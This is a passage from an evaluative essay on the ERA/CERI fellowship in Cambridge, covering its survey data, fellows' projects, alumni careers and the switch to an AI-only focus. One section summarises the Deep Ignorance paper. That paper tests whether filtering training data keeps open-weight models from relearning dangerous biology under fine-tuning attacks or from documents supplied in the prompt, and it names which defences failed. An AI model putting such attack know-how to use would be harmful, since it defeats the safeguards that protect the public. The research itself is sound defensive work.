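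Location probably still made some difference. SERI's fellows were about as committed to existential risk careers as CERI's, so a lack of interest does not explain why remote fellows made so few contacts. CHERI's fellows were less committed and had a shorter programme, yet those who met for only part of it reported about as many contacts as people who had spent the whole summer together. This gives some support to the idea that fellows can make many contacts in a week or two together. To measure how much location matters, a single programme would have to recruit fellows willing to work either remotely or in person and randomly assign them to one or the other.

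The same problem affects the finding that CERI's fellows enjoyed themselves most. Their ratings were about one point out of ten higher than those of fellows in the other programmes, and fully in-person fellows gave ratings that were higher by a similar amount. The two groups are mostly the same people, so the two results do not support each other.

Project choice could be another reason. Most CERI fellows said that more than half of their project idea was their own, while almost every SERI fellow put their share below half. The difference is at least partly due to selection, since SERI did not ask applicants for a project proposal. The responses show that CERI fellows already had the freedom in 2022 that ERA later emphasised in its theory of change, but not that this freedom improved their research or even made them happier.

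One CERI fellow reported losing 200 hours to organisational problems, about half of a ten-week programme at 40 hours a week. The same fellow rated their skill gain at 1 out of 10 but their enjoyment at 7. The author suspected that some people had misread the question about lost time and counted every hour they would have saved in perfect circumstances.

Many fellows who had worked alone thought a team would have made them more productive or the summer more fun, and nobody who had worked in a team thought they would have done better alone. But few fellows had worked in teams, and those who did may have been the ones who wanted to.

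### The 2023 scores

In ERA's survey of its 2023 fellows, the average scores were 8.4 out of 10 for knowledge gained, 7.1 for research skills and 7.7 for events. ERA thought the lower score for skills might reflect its weak training in research methods. Most criticism of events was about late planning.

ERA said that a majority of its 31 fellows replied, but not all, so the averages come from between 16 and 30 people. If critics were less likely to reply, the averages could be much too high. For example, if only 16 fellows answered the question about knowledge and the other 15 would have answered 6, the true average would be about 7.2 instead of 8.4. ERA said it tried to compensate by also collecting candid feedback in conversation, but the averages do not include those comments.

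The gap between the knowledge and skills scores is more informative than either score alone, because both averages come from the same cohort and a fellow who gives high marks to everything raises both. The gap is also consistent with a programme that relied mainly on general talks and reading groups.

The average scores for research skills, 5.7 in 2022 and 7.1 in 2023, do not show an improvement, because the two surveys used different scales and covered different groups. In 2022, a 5 meant the same gain as in an academic internship. ERA has not published the wording of its 2023 question, but it describes the scores for knowledge and events as satisfaction ratings. A fellow who learned as much as in an internship would have given a 5 in 2022, but could easily have been satisfied with that and given a 7 in 2023. The 2022 average also covers three programmes, while the 2023 average covers only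 ERA.

In both surveys, fellows valued one another highly. Networking was among the top benefits in 2022, and in 2023 many fellows rated their interactions with other fellows as the most important part of the programme. Research training looks less impressive in both years. It was roughly on a par with an internship in 2022 and had the lowest of the three published scores in 2023.

One reader of the 2022 results pointed out that if most of the benefit comes from meeting people, organisers who want to reach more people should consider running lots of retreats instead of longer fellowships. The reader suggested asking fellows what percentage of the programme's value came from each part, and the author agreed that this would have been better than tick boxes. ERA has not published these percentages for any later cohort.

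## Research, careers and the decision to focus on AI

Fellows' research and later careers are more direct evidence of what the programme achieves than their survey answers are, but it is hard to decide how much of either to credit to a summer fellowship. A paper may result directly from a fellowship project, build on one months later, or have received little from the programme beyond some money and advice.

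### Projects from 2022 and 2023

In 2022, Catherine Brewer studied governments' use of AI for surveillance. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, Brewer used case studies of similar technologies and past changes in state surveillance to predict AI-driven trends over the next 15 years. Brewer then reviewed the harms and benefits, including any connection with existential risk, and asked whether better technology could preserve the benefits with less loss of privacy. Brewer gave a symposium talk on the project, and CSER mentions no paper.

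Companies now make DNA to order, and someone could use this service to recreate a pathogen such as smallpox. Writing for policymakers, Oscar Delaney and Hanna Pálya compared two ways of screening orders, one that checks them against a list of dangerous sequences and one that uses machine learning to predict what a sequence does. They produced a policy briefing and were preparing an academic review when CSER described the project.

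Aldred marks five of that year's 19 or so talks as unavailable because of "infohazards or other reasons". An infohazard is information that could help someone do harm. That is an understandable worry about a talk on crop pests that could threaten the global food supply, but a less likely reason to withhold a talk on complying with an article of the EU's AI Act. Aldred does not say which reason applied to which talk. Anyone judging the cohort by its public talks is missing about a quarter of the total.

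Alexander Davies studied surprising generalisation in neural networks that same summer, mentored by Lauro Langosco. Six months later, *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent* (Davies, Langosco and Krueger, 2023) proposed a common explanation for two puzzles about how networks learn. In double descent, a network gets better on new examples, then worse as it overfits its training examples, then better again. In grokking, it gets nearly all the training examples right while doing no better than chance on new ones, and only much later learns the general rule.

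Their explanation is that a network learns different patterns at different speeds. Quick rules of thumb come first, then something like memorised answers, which do not carry over to new examples, and finally slower patterns that do. The share of training examples that pattern $i$ gets right at time $t$ follows an S-shaped curve:

$$p_i(t) = \frac{\gamma_i}{1 + e^{-\alpha_i(t-b_i)}}$$

Here $\gamma_i$ is the largest share the pattern can get right, $\alpha_i$ is its learning speed and $b_i$ is the moment when it improves fastest. Each pattern also has a score from 0 to 1 for how well it works on new examples. Suppose that by the end of training, a memorising pattern with a score of 0 and a slow pattern with a score of 1 both get every training example right. If the network relied on them equally, it would get half the new examples right. The model therefore also assumes that the network relies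 on the slow pattern instead once it has learned it, which raises the figure to 100%.

The model has so many adjustable numbers that its ability to reproduce both curves is not very impressive. A better test is the prediction that grokking should also appear as networks get bigger, not only as they train for longer. Davies and colleagues were the first to show this, though only on one artificial task. They trained small networks of different sizes on division modulo 97, which is like clock arithmetic with 97 hours. They do not mention CERI in the paper, but given the topic and the mentor, it very probably grew out of the fellowship. How much of the work Davies did that summer is unknown.

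The connection is clearer for Claire Dennis, whose 2023 project on the UN's role in governing AI led to a paper within weeks. In *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*, Hausenloy and Dennis (2023) argue that the UN should build norms and consensus and leave technical regulation to others. They consider the international bodies for nuclear energy, particle physics, aviation and climate science as models, and conclude that none would fit. A few companies, mostly American, have most of the expertise and computing power, while the UN is an organisation of states.

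Their eight recommendations to a planned UN advisory body include worldwide consultations on acceptable risk. They also want the body to call for a halt to open releases of the most advanced models until there is a globally acceptable system for taking such risks. Their argument about the UN's limits is more convincing than their timetable. They warn that UN processes are slow, but their most ambitious schedule has a draft Universal Declaration on AI ready in about a year. The working paper has not been peer reviewed. Its acknowledgements do not name ERA, but ERA says Dennis worked on it as a fellow.

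In *Go Mobilize*, Charlie Harrison asked whether protesters could slow down AI. Harrison spent 70 to 80 hours researching protests against genetically modified crops and surveyed six historians, then spent ten more hours on social movements to draw lessons for AI. One conclusion was that campaigners should emphasise the injustice of continued AI development, such as the public's lack of say in what companies build. Harrison was less confident about these lessons than about the history, and disclosed having taken part in AI protests. One weakness of the comparison, which Harrison raised in the comments as charlieh943, is that many AI researchers are themselves protesting, whereas Greenpeace and farmers led the campaign against modified crops.

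A companion piece, *Efficacy of AI Activism* (Harrison, 2023), covers more cases in less depth. Harrison spent two to four hours on each case and estimated how much the protests had mattered. For Kazakhstan's denuclearisation in the early 1990s, the estimate was 5 to 15 percentage points. Harrison explained in a comment on the piece that this is the probability of the outcome with protests minus the probability without them. A few hours of reading is weak support for such an estimate, though giving a specific number makes it easier to dispute. Both pieces credit the ERA project.

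### Deep Ignorance

Since the switch to AI in 2024, fellows have studied topics such as "reliance drills" for monitoring how dependent people are on AI, and how misalignment compounds when several AI systems interact. The most ambitious paper connected with these cohorts is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). It describes an attempt to stop open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, from learning dangerous biology in the first place.

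Developers usually add safeguards after a model has learned from a large collection of text. Someone with the model's weights can typically undo them with a few hundred steps of further training. O'Brien and colleagues instead removed the relevant documents before training. Their software flagged every document containing at least two terms from a list. The stricter version deleted all flagged documents, about 8% of those in the main training set. A milder version used a small classifier in the last phase of training to keep flagged documents that looked harmless. The team then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (word fragments).

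The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests but much worse on questions about the filtered topics. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training on the kind of text the filter had removed, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training could.

The attack was still small, using less than a thousandth as much text as the original training, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that running it for longer would cost an attacker little. They think good data would be harder to get, since the dataset they used and its accompanying tests cost over $200,000 to make. Filtering also does not help if an attacker supplies the missing information in the prompt. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, helped with this, but none of the defences they tried withstood further training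 combined with supplied documents. The tests were multiple-choice questions about fairly harmless biology, used as a proxy for dangerous biology, and the models were weaker than others of their size.

ERA deserves only a small part of the credit for this work. Kyle O'Brien was a fellow in summer 2025, and *Deep Ignorance* came out that August, but ERA lists a different fellowship project for him, called *Deep Forgetting*. It also says that he had recently finished a contract with EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, the two main organisations behind *Deep Ignorance*. The team probably did most of the work before the fellowship, since they could hardly have trained and attacked all those models in a few weeks. The paper credits the original idea to Stella Biderman of EleutherAI and acknowledges the fellowship for part of O'Brien's financial support.

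An unnamed 2025 fellow says in a testimonial published by ERA that the programme had "a big counterfactual impact" on the paper and on how the team promoted it. Advice from the research manager, speakers and other fellows persuaded the fellow to focus on reaching people at leading AI companies. The claim is plausible, and this focus could matter a lot because the method only helps if developers adopt it.

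Two other former fellows contributed. Davies, by then at the UK institute, is a co-author, and Jai Patel coordinated the collaboration between the two organisations. This fits ERA's hope that fellows will go on to work together, although these fellows may well have done so because they shared an employer.

### What alumni did next

ERA has published only one estimate of how many fellows stay in the field. In 2023, it estimated that roughly 80% of alumni were doing relevant work, including community-building, and roughly 60% were doing direct research. Most were still studying for degrees. ERA said it had relied on "some personal contact and rough googling".

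The estimate covered the 2021 and 2022 cohorts, about 34 people in total, so 80% is about 27 people and 60% is about 20. The estimate is probably too high, because people who publish on AI safety are easier to find online than people who left the field. For example, if ERA could trace only 25 of the 34 and found 20 still in the field, it would report 80%. If the other nine had all left, the true figure would be 59%.

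Even if accurate, the 80% figure would be weak evidence of counterfactual impact, because fellows in the 2022 joint survey were already fairly sure of staying in the field when they arrived. Without the programme, the figure might have been 75% or 40%. In a cohort of 30, the programme would have added one or two people in the first case and twelve in the second. ERA's promised impact evaluation might have helped, but it has not appeared.

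The six alumni stories that ERA published in 2023 give some idea of how the programme might make a difference. Sarah Weiler, a 2022 fellow who reviewed approaches to nuclear risk, later heard from staff at two research organisations who wanted to work on a joint project. She said this would have been very unlikely without the fellowship. Iyngkarran Kumar, who modelled cyber attacks by advanced AI, thought it "highly likely" that he would not have had his research job without the fellowship. Harrison was unsure about staying in the field but found it a much more realistic option than before.

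These are people's own guesses about what would otherwise have happened, and they had reasons to be generous. The guesses are still useful, especially where a fellow can name the contact that led to the job or project. ERA called the six unrepresentative and said the post was not meant to prove impact. Some of the stories also came too early to show much about careers. Harrison's protest research was still unpublished when ERA wrote the post, so ERA probably wrote it within about two months of the end of that summer's programme.

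O'Brien's case shows how hard these accounts are to interpret. In October 2025, O'Brien (2025) called the fellowship "my gateway into pursuing AGI safety research full-time" and announced that he would become a research manager for the winter programme. But according to his ERA profile, he had started pursuing safety research full-time after losing his job at Microsoft earlier that year, and had already completed the contract that led to *Deep Ignorance*. Both accounts could be true if the fellowship turned a trial period into a career. He might also have continued in safety research without it.

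The current alumni page is the weakest of the three pieces of evidence on how many fellows stay. It names 27 people working on risks from advanced AI, out of more than 200 fellows across ERA's programmes. They include three at the UK AI Security Institute, four at the Centre for the Governance of AI and two at RAND. Brewer now works at Coefficient Giving, ERA's main known funder. The list does show that some fellows reach serious employers.

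The page cannot show what proportion of fellows work on AI risk. The 27 people listed are at most 13.5% of all fellows, but ERA chose whom to include and calls them only "some" of its alumni. The page would look the same whether the true share was 20% or 80%. It excludes anyone who left the field or who works on pandemics or nuclear weapons. It is also partly out of date, since it places Dennis at Microsoft in one paragraph and at the Centre for the Governance of AI in the list below. An earlier version from ERA gave only the Centre job.

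### Dropping the other risks

When ERA opened applications for 2024, it said in a note at the end of the announcement that the fellowship would now cover only AI, to direct its resources towards "an increasingly capable emerging technology". It suggested that people interested in other risks apply to the University of Chicago's fellowship.

Two former research managers objected in the comments. The first, who had managed the AI governance fellows and briefly been associate director, was almost certainly Moritz von Knebel, since the second calls them Moritz. The second, a former climate fellow and manager who posts as GideonF, is Gideon Futerman, whose profile mentions the CERI fellowship and work on solar geoengineering, the subject of Futerman's 2022 project.

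Von Knebel pointed out that AI had been just as much an emerging technology in 2023, and asked what had changed. ERA gave two reasons. One was Cambridge's strength in AI, including two university research groups that partnered with the programme and an AI safety group in the same building. The other, which ERA called more crucial, was the success of its AI alumni. It cited the six published alumni stories, four of which were about fellows who had continued with AI safety projects.

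The second reason is very weak because ERA picked those six people itself and told readers not to treat them as representative. All four had also worked on AI during the fellowship, so the count mostly reflects whom ERA chose to write about.

Von Knebel added that AI fellows had been more numerous and, on average, more senior, and that jobs in AI had been multiplying. Futerman noted that there had been only seven climate fellows in total. Five of them were in the latest summer, and perhaps three of those five had been available for work for more than three months. These numbers are too small for a sensible comparison of careers.

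Futerman also said that 75% of the 2022 fellows in one non-AI area now had jobs or PhD offers related to AI risk, about the same success rate as the AI fellows. Futerman did not name the area, but it was probably nuclear risk, since Aldred's list has four nuclear projects, six biosecurity fellows and two climate fellows. The 75% was therefore probably three people, which is too few to establish a rate, though ERA's own evidence is no stronger.

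The critics were less persuasive about location. Von Knebel said the local AI institutes had been there for years, and that CSER's presence would equally justify covering many risks. Futerman thought Cambridge's real advantage was collaboration between fields, and that London might suit an AI programme better. But ERA was already in Cambridge and only had to decide what to do there. Having good AI mentors nearby is a reasonable consideration, even if it is not new.

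Futerman's best argument for the change, which ERA had made only in passing, was that junior people can get jobs in AI safety and governance much more easily than jobs on existential risk in some other fields. Training people for jobs that do not exist is a poor use of money. But easy access to jobs also makes it more likely that AI fellows would have found one without the fellowship. Futerman knew of a few rejected applicants who seemed to have done so, and added that a fellow who gets a job may only displace someone almost as good. Fellows in some other areas were less committed to existential risk when they arrived, so the programme might have changed their plans more, though less predictably.

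Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of AI fellows end up working in their field and 80% would have done so without the programme, while for climate fellows the figures are 50% and 20%. The AI track looks more successful, but it adds one person to its field for every ten fellows and the climate track adds three. ERA should still prefer AI if it thinks one extra AI researcher is worth more than three extra climate researchers. Some people in the field think so, but that is a judgement about the size of the risks, which alumni stories cannot settle. Futerman was not at all sure, but concluded that the arguments on balance favoured the switch. That seems about right, although ERA would have made a better case by arguing directly that AI was the more urgent problem.

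The careers of fellows who changed fields can support either a mixed programme or an AI-only one. Delaney worked on DNA screening in 2022, then managed research at ERA, and is now at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Hamza Chaudhry, who studied the global governance of biological risks that same summer, is now at the Future of Life Institute, which ERA lists among organisations working on AI risk. Their careers suggest that a mixed programme can also bring people into AI, perhaps including some who would not have applied to an AI-only fellowship in 2022. But if fellows from other areas tend to move into AI anyway, it may be more efficient to train them in it from the start. Two cases are too few to show which effect is larger, and ERA's list would leave out any biosecurity fellow who stayed in biosecurity.

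The focus on AI also excluded less work than the old list of subjects suggests. In 2022 Peter Rautenbach studied how flaws in machine learning could raise the risk of nuclear war if militaries build it into their early-warning systems, and CSER reports that the project drew on both nuclear theory and AI safety research. An AI-only programme could still accept that project, but it would have no obvious place for Sam Pritchard's work on detecting disease outbreaks sooner in West Africa, or for Weiler's review of the nuclear field.
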